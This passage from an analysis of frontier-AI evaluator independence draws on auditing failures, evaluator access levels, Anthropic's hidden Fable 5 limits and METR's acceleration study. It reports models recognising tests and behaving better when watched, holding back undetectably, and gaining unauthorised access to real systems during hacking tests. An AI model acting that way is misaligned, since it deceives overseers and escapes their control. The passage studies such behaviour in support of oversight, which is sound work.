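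Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the gradual version of this process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. A professional makes small accommodations without noticing how much they add up. Heavier penalties are a poor remedy for an error that people don't know they are making. Disclosure may not help much either. In a 2002 article summarised by Martin, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that investors cannot accurately correct for a conflict of interest even when they know about it, and that disclosing one may make auditors more biased.

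The Gujarat results limit this argument. Affiliation does not make impartial work impossible, because the same audit firms became much more truthful when the way they were paid and checked changed. The Gujarat and accounting results probably differ because a pollutant concentration leaves little to interpretation, whereas the accounting problems were chosen for their ambiguity. AI testing includes both kinds of decision. Checks and penalties might deter a tester from deliberately leaving a successful attack out of a report, but an honest evaluator could still misjudge, in the developer's favour, whether three days of elicitation were enough.

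### Enron, the 737 MAX and PIP implants

Famous failures are weaker evidence about the size of the bias, because people investigate them but not the many audits that went well. Investigations of failures are useful for showing, step by step, how a warning failed to reach the people who needed it.

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts. In 2000, Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen removed him from its Enron work in 2001. Andersen had found at least some of the problems, but Enron had more influence over the firm than Bass did. Andersen staff later shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm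 of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but the firm had already lost its business.

US law changed after Enron, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. As Duflo and colleagues note, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors under an oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to clients. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, had asked for companies to be required to rotate auditors, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

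In aviation, some of the people who check an aircraft are employed by its manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false data from a single sensor. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to such a fault in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

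The survey shows that the pressure was widespread but doesn't establish that it caused the silence about this test. Boeing's representatives may have thought that pilots would react faster in service, or that someone else would tell the FAA. The case does show that a regulator can miss an important result when it relies on the manufacturer's staff to pass it on. An AI company's internal testers are in a similar position to Boeing's representatives when only they have seen a worrying result.

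The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. It had obtained its European certificate through TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection body that it hired. According to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice, TÜV visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined the implants or the company's business records. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

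Payment is only one possible reason that TÜV missed the fraud at PIP, a case often cited as a lesson about paid inspectors. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it, and the court ruled that European law did not impose a general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants. An inspector with no financial tie might have missed the fraud too if it had followed the same procedure. We can't tell from the published facts whether the client's money made TÜV less curious or the procedure was too weak to catch a manufacturer willing to lie.

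### Would auditors risk their reputations?

The main argument against expecting much bias is that an auditor's reports are worth buying only if outsiders believe them, so a scandal over one client can drive away all the others. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. On this account, a large, well-known firm has little to gain from pleasing any one client, and the risk of bias is greater with a small, unknown firm.

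The argument has some support. If rating agencies did predict defaults better after issuers began paying them, they were not simply selling their grades. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* also reports less bias when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot an inaccurate rating. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that a minority of auditors did good work even under the old system.

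But an audit firm in Gujarat could win business through a reputation for leniency, because factories looking for an auditor wanted favourable reports. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests that the better auditors survived by using their good name to protect selected clients from the regulator. Plants with high-quality auditors incurred fewer costly penalties, and these auditors appeared to earn more, although the estimates are imprecise. This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since cleaner plants might have chosen better auditors.

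The market punished Andersen, as the reputation argument predicts, but the prospect of punishment had not prevented the audit failure at Enron, perhaps partly because a firm's interests differ from those of the people who run its audits. Losing Enron as a client would have been a small loss for Andersen but a disaster for the Houston partner in charge of the account. Moore and colleagues add that a client's displeasure is immediate, while a lawsuit is uncertain and may be years away. An auditor who sincerely believes a biased conclusion also will not see it as a risk to their reputation.

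Reputation therefore seems to protect the quality of an audit only where someone discovers errors reasonably soon and can influence who gets the next job. Bond investors eventually learn which borrowers default. In Gujarat, the regulator rarely learned which readings were false, and the factories hired the auditors. AI evaluators have a public reputation among researchers, which some of them value highly, but the developer still decides who tests its next model.

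### What a clean report is worth

A calculation with invented numbers can show how much it matters when detected problems go unreported. Let *p* be the chance before testing that a model is dangerous, *s* the chance that the tester detects the danger if it exists, and *r* the chance that a detected danger gets into the report. Assume there are no false alarms, so a safe model always receives a clean report.

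A dangerous model gets a clean report if the tester misses the danger or finds it and the report leaves it out. The chance of this is 1 − *sr*. The chance that a model is dangerous and has a clean report is therefore *p*(1 − *sr*), while the chance of a clean report for any model, safe or dangerous, is 1 − *psr*. Dividing the first of these quantities by the second gives the chance of danger that remains after a clean report:

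*p*(1 − *sr*) / (1 − *psr*)

Suppose that one model in five is dangerous, so *p* = 0.2.

| Illustrative case | *s* | *r* | Chance of danger after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled tester, all findings reported | 0.8 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Skilled tester, half of findings reported | 0.8 | 0.5 | 13.0% |
| Weak tester, all findings reported | 0.3 | 1 | 14.9% |
| Best of three skilled, honest tests | 0.8 each | 1 for each test | 10.9% |

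A clean report from a skilled and candid tester lowers the risk from 20% to under 5%. If only half of the detected problems reach the report, a clean report looks the same to the reader, but the remaining risk is nearly three times as high.

A clean report from the weak tester, which hides nothing, is worth slightly less than one from the skilled tester who reports half of the problems. Detection and reporting enter the formula only as the product *sr*, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. If an evaluator gets better access by staying close to the developer, cutting that tie could make its reports more candid but still leave readers worse off if it then found far fewer problems.

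The last case can arise even when every tester is honest. A developer commissions three independent tests and publishes only the most favourable. A dangerous model then gets a clean report unless all three tests catch it. The chance of that is 0.8³, or 51.2%, so a dangerous model passes 48.8% of the time. If the developer had to publish all three results and all were clean, the remaining risk would be about 0.2%. In practice it would be higher, because testers who use similar methods tend to miss the same things.

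Bond issuers do a version of this, called rating shopping, when they look for the agency that will give the highest grade. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) cites ample evidence that rating shopping leads agencies to inflate grades to win business, but he doubts that ending issuer payment would be enough to make ratings more accurate. The calculation leaves out this grade inflation, so the 10.9% results from selection alone.

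The Gujarat figures provide real-world examples of *sr*. Under the old system, auditors reported only about 35% of violations and either never measured or concealed the rest. Under the new system, they reported about 86%. With these rates, the remaining risk in the AI example would be 14.0% and 3.4%, respectively. No evidence suggests that AI evaluators are as unreliable as Gujarat's auditors were, but the comparison shows that changing how testers work can matter as much as a large change in their skill.

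If testers never raise false alarms, as assumed above, any danger they report is real, however much they depend on the developer. Such dependence therefore gives readers little reason to doubt an alarming result, such as the finding that led OpenAI to treat GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, but more reason to doubt a reassuring one. Real tests do produce false alarms, however, and an evaluator that needs donations or publicity might have reason to exaggerate.

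### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Evidence from other trades does not give a figure for the bias in AI testing. Gujarat's auditors competed on price for routine work that often cost more to do than they were paid. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which charges developers nothing, may be far less inclined to hide a problem. But they may depend more on each developer, because only a few companies build frontier models, while a Gujarat auditor who lost one client could look for another among hundreds of factories.

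That small number also makes bias hard to study. Duflo and colleagues could compare hundreds of plants and thousands of readings, and 42 audit firms were working in the first year. A researcher who randomly assigned evaluators to the few frontier models released in a year would struggle to tell the evaluator's effect from differences between the models.

Honest reports in Gujarat changed what factories did because the regulator could enforce a legal limit and close plants. A more honest report may not have the same effect when a developer sets its own warning scores and decides for itself whether to release.

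The greatest difference is that AI safety verdicts are harder to check than pollution readings. An engineer could measure the same chimney ten days later, using the same method, and judge whether an auditor's reading was plausible. This made it possible to detect false reports, estimate how common they were and pay auditors for accuracy. AI testers can repeat some findings, such as a jailbreak, in the same way. But there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is overall, or of how likely it is to misbehave outside a test. If one evaluator finds nothing and another finds a serious problem, the first may have been lenient, or the second may have used a better method, had more time or tested a different version. A researcher would need to know which before estimating how much of the difference came from dependence on the developer.

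## How much of a model and a company must a tester see?

Testers' dependence on the developer can affect what they report, and the developer also limits what they can find by controlling their access. In the calculation above, access mainly affects *s*, the chance that a tester detects a danger that exists. How much a tester needs to see depends on the claim it wants to check.

### What each grade of access can test

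Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, so they ask it 100 hard virology questions through the public interface, and it answers 20 correctly. That score is a fair measure of what an ordinary customer would get by asking directly, but a poor measure of what the model knows, because filters may have blocked many of the other answers.

Filters, also called classifiers, are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. When the developer turns them off, the score rises to 35, so the tester can measure how much the filters were lowering it. But the model still refuses some questions because of its training, so an attacker with a good jailbreak might score well above 35.

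A helpful-only version answers 70. This score is the best of the three for estimating what someone could obtain by defeating every safeguard or stealing the model. It can't show how well the public version resists attack, because the two versions were trained differently.

Reading the model's chain of thought helps a tester explain the 30 remaining failures. The tester can check whether the model tried to answer a question and got the biology wrong, or wrote that it should hold back. But a model may hold back without writing this down, so innocent-looking reasoning doesn't prove that it did its best.

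White-box access lets a tester examine a model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The tester can then look for activation patterns associated with deliberate underperformance. But the tester can't learn from weights and activations which tools the company will connect to the model after release, or who will get to use it.

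The remaining grades concern the company. A tester who has the training data can check whether it included the 100 questions. If it did, a high score might reflect memorised answers. The tester can't determine from the data alone what the model can do.

Logs record what a model did in earlier tests or in real use, including things no evaluator thought to test for. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. Testers can therefore use logs to check a claim about how many such incidents occurred, but only within the activity that the company recorded and handed over.

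Internal documents and staff interviews can show whether a company followed its own release procedure or overruled its safety team. They don't measure the model itself, and employees who fear for their jobs may not be candid.

### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out how they can meet their duties under the AI Act, promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code does not define this in practical terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to fill the gap. They treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate matters, and combine them into three levels:

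- **AL1** gives evaluators at least 20 business days to query the model, with its filters on or off. They also get helpful-only versions, versions from earlier in training and the chain of thought. The developer outlines the training data, describes its safeguards and states what its internal tests found.
- **AL2** adds the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and the filters' responses. The developer also describes its internal test methods in detail.
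- **AL3** adds activations, gradients (which measure how small changes inside the model would alter its output) and direct access to the filters. Evaluators see a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal reports and transcripts, and have more than 20 business days.

The researchers think AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a model with a significant jump in ability, and AL3 one with a still larger jump, where the release decision depends on the results. They match the levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They accept that the Code allows other readings.

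Some researchers argue that wider access to a model reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. A tester who can only send prompts can try only a tiny part of what users might type, and may have to repeat each prompt many times to see a rare response. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the probability the model assigns to each word can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. But the calculation covers only one exact wording, and a harmful answer can take many forms.

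False alarms can come from a faulty test or a lucky run. An evaluator with more time can repeat the test, and one who knows how the developer ran its own version can find out why their results differ. Developers benefit from these checks too, because an overstated danger could delay a product needlessly.

Extra access of one kind doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. Complete documentation won't help much in finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. An evaluator with only three days also has little time to read the documentation. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with one to three weeks often find only obvious faults. Longer tests cause delay, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

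### What outside testers have received

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared outside testing at eight developers, using, in part, the companies' own survey answers. For most developers, the Institute reports the longest and deepest access any evaluator received, so a typical evaluator may have had less. The access time for Anthropic's model comes from Charnock and colleagues.

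| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Deepest access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than a week | Pre-release versions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Filters off; helpful-only or base model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | Filters off |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | Helpful-only or base model |
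| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | No outside testing mentioned | None mentioned |

No developer reported giving white-box access, and Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed model. They also believed that no company had allowed more than 20 business days (four weeks) for testing. xAI's survey answer contradicts this, but xAI didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them to confirm it. The number of weeks also doesn't show how much testing was possible, because some developers limited queries. Google and xAI set higher caps for evaluators than for customers, while Z.ai set no limit.

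Publication terms also varied. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review that could lead to redactions. OpenAI required approval to publish anything learned before release, and Z.ai required no approval once the model was released.

Information from 2026 suggests that testers got deeper access in some cases but not more time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that outside evaluators tested versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. OpenAI gave testers up to three weeks with GPT-5, while Apollo and SecureBio had a few days with GPT-6 Astra, but those two cases don't prove that access periods have become shorter.

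Government institutes have sometimes seen more of the safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. All of this came before Anthropic and OpenAI made their arrangements with outside evaluators in autumn 2026.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its filters redirected many requests about biology, chemistry and hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

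Requests for help with building frontier AI systems were handled differently. Fable 5 would answer them, but less well. The original system card, which Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". According to the passage Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the methods included rewriting the prompt and using steering vectors, which push a model's activations in a chosen direction.

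Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics objected that users could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. The problem was worse for outside testers, who could not tell whether a poor answer about training a large model meant that Fable 5 lacked the skill or that Anthropic had suppressed it.

Anthropic's account supports the complaint, but only for part of the model. The company had disclosed in a 319-page document that the safeguard existed, and had hidden only its use in a given conversation. Blocks on biology and hacking were visible from the start. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That estimate gives little reassurance to an evaluator testing whether a model can speed up AI research, because such an evaluator sends exactly the kind of request that the safeguard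 targeted.

Anthropic feared that Fable 5 would help other developers build similarly risky systems without comparable safeguards. That fear explains why Anthropic restricted the model better than it explains why the restriction was hidden. Anthropic may have hidden it partly because determined users who can see a block know when to rephrase a request. Within two days of the release, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and changed the safeguard to openly pass restricted requests to an Opus model.

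Evaluators who had versions without harmlessness training had an advantage over the public. But the hidden limits could still have been active in those versions, because rewriting prompts and steering activations are separate from that training.

Making blocks visible solved only part of the measurement problem. Users of Anthropic's apps now saw a notice when a request was blocked. In the developer interface, a blocked request failed with a stated reason unless the developer had chosen to pass it to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice on a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, accuracy was 93.18%, which ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, accuracy fell to 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

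Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long computer tasks in the test Agents' Last Exam. Some switches to Opus 4.8 happened mid-task and appeared only in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to work out which model had done what. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions.

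A tester could avoid some of this confusion by using an unfiltered version, but The Batch points out that the score would describe a system the public can't use. Testers need both scores, the unfiltered one to assess what a thief or a successful attacker could do, and the filtered one to assess what customers can do while the current filters last. The problem continues beyond Fable 5, because Anthropic released another such pair on 1 September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

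### Apollo's argument for looking inside

Some evaluators think that even access to an unfiltered model with visible reasoning is no longer enough. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, starts from the fact that models sometimes recognise a test and behave better in it. A tester who sees only text can notice this if the model writes in its chain of thought that it is probably being tested, but may otherwise mistake good behaviour in the test for good behaviour in general.

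An experiment by Apollo and OpenAI suggests that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. When they removed passages about being in a test from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Testers can't edit a model's reasoning this way through an ordinary interface.

Anthropic's staff also examined the activations of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. They found signs that the model recognised it was being tested, but did not write this down, at a rate of 6.5%. Its written reasoning showed such awareness at a rate of only 0.8%. An evaluator who could read only the reasoning would have missed most of these signs. When Anthropic suppressed the activation patterns linked to test awareness, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

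Apollo wants outside evaluators to have at least the raw chain of thought, the ability to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also asks for parity, meaning that if a developer's own tests relied on some form of access, outsiders should get its equivalent unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Under this rule, nobody has to agree first on what ideal access would be, because the developer has already found the method useful. But if a company never examines its models' internals, parity doesn't entitle outsiders to examine them either.

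Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from deeper access, so it has a stake in the question. Its evidence also comes from a developer's own staff and from a joint project with another developer. That evidence is good support for the claim that tests limited to text can miss something, but weaker support for the claim that outsiders with the same tools would catch what insiders overlook. And a pattern that usually appears when a model recognizes a test doesn't prove that the model recognized one in a particular case.

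### Why developers limit access

A developer may have invested heavily in its model's weights, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. Smaller leaks can also do damage. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who tests filters learns how to get round them, and one with a helpful-only model could use it for a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. The developer's staff must set up and supervise secure access, often while they are preparing a release.

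Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sorted these risks into an Access–Risk Matrix in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project. They drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and evaluators. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, and a low rating means the access helps only indirectly. The table gives the ratings for five of the risks.

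| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Copying of methods | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
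| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

The RUSI researchers call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their examples come from outside AI evaluation. One of the closest is Meta's LLaMA model. Meta sent it to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone then posted it online, including its weights.

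The matrix also makes Apollo's request look riskier than it is, because it puts weights and activations in the same row. Much of the high theft rating reflects the risk of someone copying the weights, but an evaluator can read activations through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The high rating for bypassing safeguards through prompts and outputs also needs careful interpretation, because ordinary customers will have the same access once the model is released.

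The label "AL1" can also cause confusion. Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels from Charnock and colleagues but move the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2, so a developer that promises "AL1 access" could be including the raw chain of thought or leaving it out.

### Which objections the precautions answer

The precautions in the RUSI paper work best against the theft of model weights. Evaluators can work through a remote interface, in a room on the developer's premises, or in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that protects the data inside it. If Meta had offered LLaMA only in one of these ways, the researchers who used it would have had no copy to leak. A skilled evaluator might still reconstruct parts of a model from its outputs, but developers can make this harder by limiting queries and watching for suspicious patterns. Charnock and colleagues admit that some privacy-protecting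 tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

Accidental leaks are also fairly easy to reduce. Accounts can expire automatically, evaluators can log in with physical security keys, and contracts can require them to destroy data and report breaches. These measures are standard in cybersecurity and don't depend on new research.

Precautions are less effective against an evaluator who leaks on purpose or remembers how the developer trains its models. Vetting lowers the risk, and a contract lets the developer sue afterwards, but neither can make an evaluator forget what they learned. The case for caution is strongest for details that a competitor could use at once, such as training methods.

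Some precautions could weaken the test they are meant to protect. The RUSI paper recommends that developers and evaluators log and review sessions, and that developers examine the pattern of queries. The EU Code, however, commits signatories not to undermine a test by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's permission. A developer that sees the questions could prepare the next model for them. One compromise would be to log who connected and when, and have someone outside the developer hold the session contents in case theft is suspected.

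The precautions do least to answer the objection about staff time, because most of them require more of it. The RUSI paper makes developers responsible for all the technical controls. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a single contact person and using standard terms, which would save some negotiation. They also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments. But a company that volunteers for a week of limited testing may reasonably think that a month of white-box testing would be too burdensome. The researchers' view that developers could provide AL2 today is better supported, because companies have already provided several parts of it.

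The security risks that Charnock and colleagues list also include harm to a developer's reputation if worrying behaviour by its model became public. Enclaves and expiring passwords don't reduce that risk, and they shouldn't, because the public may need to know about such behaviour.

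## What did evaluators working inside Anthropic find, and what could they publish?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR much more access than a few days with a new model. In October, it gave six METR staff company laptops and office space. In a separate project, METR had been studying Anthropic's internal records since August to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version.

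### Amodei's pledge and the October terms

In an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring evaluators inside the company. He wanted AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. He also named METR as a suitable evaluator, according to an Associated Press story published by ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators similar access. The Straits Times reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight.

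A tester who receives a finished model can learn little about how the company made it. Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to employees. They could then verify whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and look for blind spots, according to ITPro. Many details were still undecided in September.

Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR staff can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), a Reuters story in CNA, reports these terms.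 *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* (2026), UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

METR's terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- **First tier:** Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
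- **Second tier:** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which evaluators can challenge in public.
- **Third tier:** Evaluators get access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those of the second tier. METR was the only evaluator at this level in October.

The difference in publication rights matters for SecureBio's current work because it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, a periodic document in which the company presents its arguments about how dangerous its models are and whether its safeguards are adequate. In that chapter, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons had been off for eleven months in about 133 million chats with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million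 contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) called this the most serious matter in the document. Anthropic let SecureBio publish a pilot review of the previous report, and said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights after this one.

METR's rights have limits too. CNA says METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News says Anthropic can have the same three categories of information removed from METR's reports. Both descriptions may be correct, but the difference matters because missing information could lead METR to the wrong conclusion, while a redaction leaves its conclusion intact but harder for readers to check.

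Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026) that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and would leave some unread. This is one vendor's opinion, and nobody has measured how much the team reads. METR is small, so it could not easily send much larger teams to several developers.

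### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

If AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, each new model could arrive sooner than the last. This process, called recursive self-improvement, would leave less time to check each model before its developer used it to build the next. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has begun, because they usually learn about a model only when the developer releases it.

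METR worked on this question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the company had started the process with METR earlier in the year and that it was separate from the embedding programme. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, while in the embedding programme it can redact only narrow categories.

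Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reproduces METR's summary of what METR saw at Anthropic. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently it trained its models, and data on its use of computing power. METR also saw staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. It held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic and METR had agreed in advance on a wide scope for the interviews that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a few requests for data because it considered the information too sensitive.

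Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data for it, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believed that nobody else at the company knew more than they did about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably made the assessment much better informed, but it also meant that METR depended on Anthropic's staff to find and explain the evidence. The accounting experiments described earlier suggest that working closely with one side can influence an adviser's judgment even when the adviser's pay does not depend on it.

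METR took no payment for the assessment beyond the access and free tokens it receives from developers, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

METR's evaluators saw how Anthropic had scored its newest models but did not run their own tests on the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither asked for nor received the access to do so.

### Is Anthropic moving twice as fast?

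Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better about twice as quickly by October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if it is clear what the model has to do and how to judge the result, as with a programming problem that comes with automatic tests. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and some members disagreed with the main conclusion.

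The clearest public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

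Anthropic had already published a lower estimate of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. There were three, labelled Models 2, 3 and 4 in the report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. METR could put them on the same timeline as released models by using the date most Anthropic employees got access to each.

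The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the benchmark result look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

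METR also gave reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and the gains may not carry over to open-ended research. In the other direction, METR might have given too little weight to the possibility that progress will speed up again as AI takes over more research tasks.

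Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions, which take little thought, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

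An invented example shows how both numbers could be roughly right. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, five spent writing code and five waiting while a model trains. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the coding takes about 0.4 days but the training still takes five. The whole experiment then takes 5.4 days, less than a twofold speedup. Researchers can also use the time they save to run more experiments, as one told METR, but each one needs computing power, and some will lead nowhere.

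In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) had tried to estimate the effect from public information. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that if each line was as useful as before, coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's effective output. Colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions, which are open to question because AI may write longer or less valuable code.

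| Estimate | What it compares | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Growth in benchmark scores, without the newest unreleased models | Anthropic |
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in benchmark scores after and before October 2025, with unreleased models | METR |
| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026 and in March 2024 to October 2025 | Most of the METR team |
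| More than 2 times | One researcher's output with and without coding agents | Kwa |
| About 12 times | Employees' sense of their own productivity with and without AI | Anthropic staff |

### How much of the increase came from AI

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons other than AI doing research. METR confidently ruled out one of them, faster growth in the computing power used for training. Hiring was harder to dismiss, and one Anthropic researcher said it was probably the largest factor. METR thought that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. It called the 80% figure a subjective and very uncertain estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

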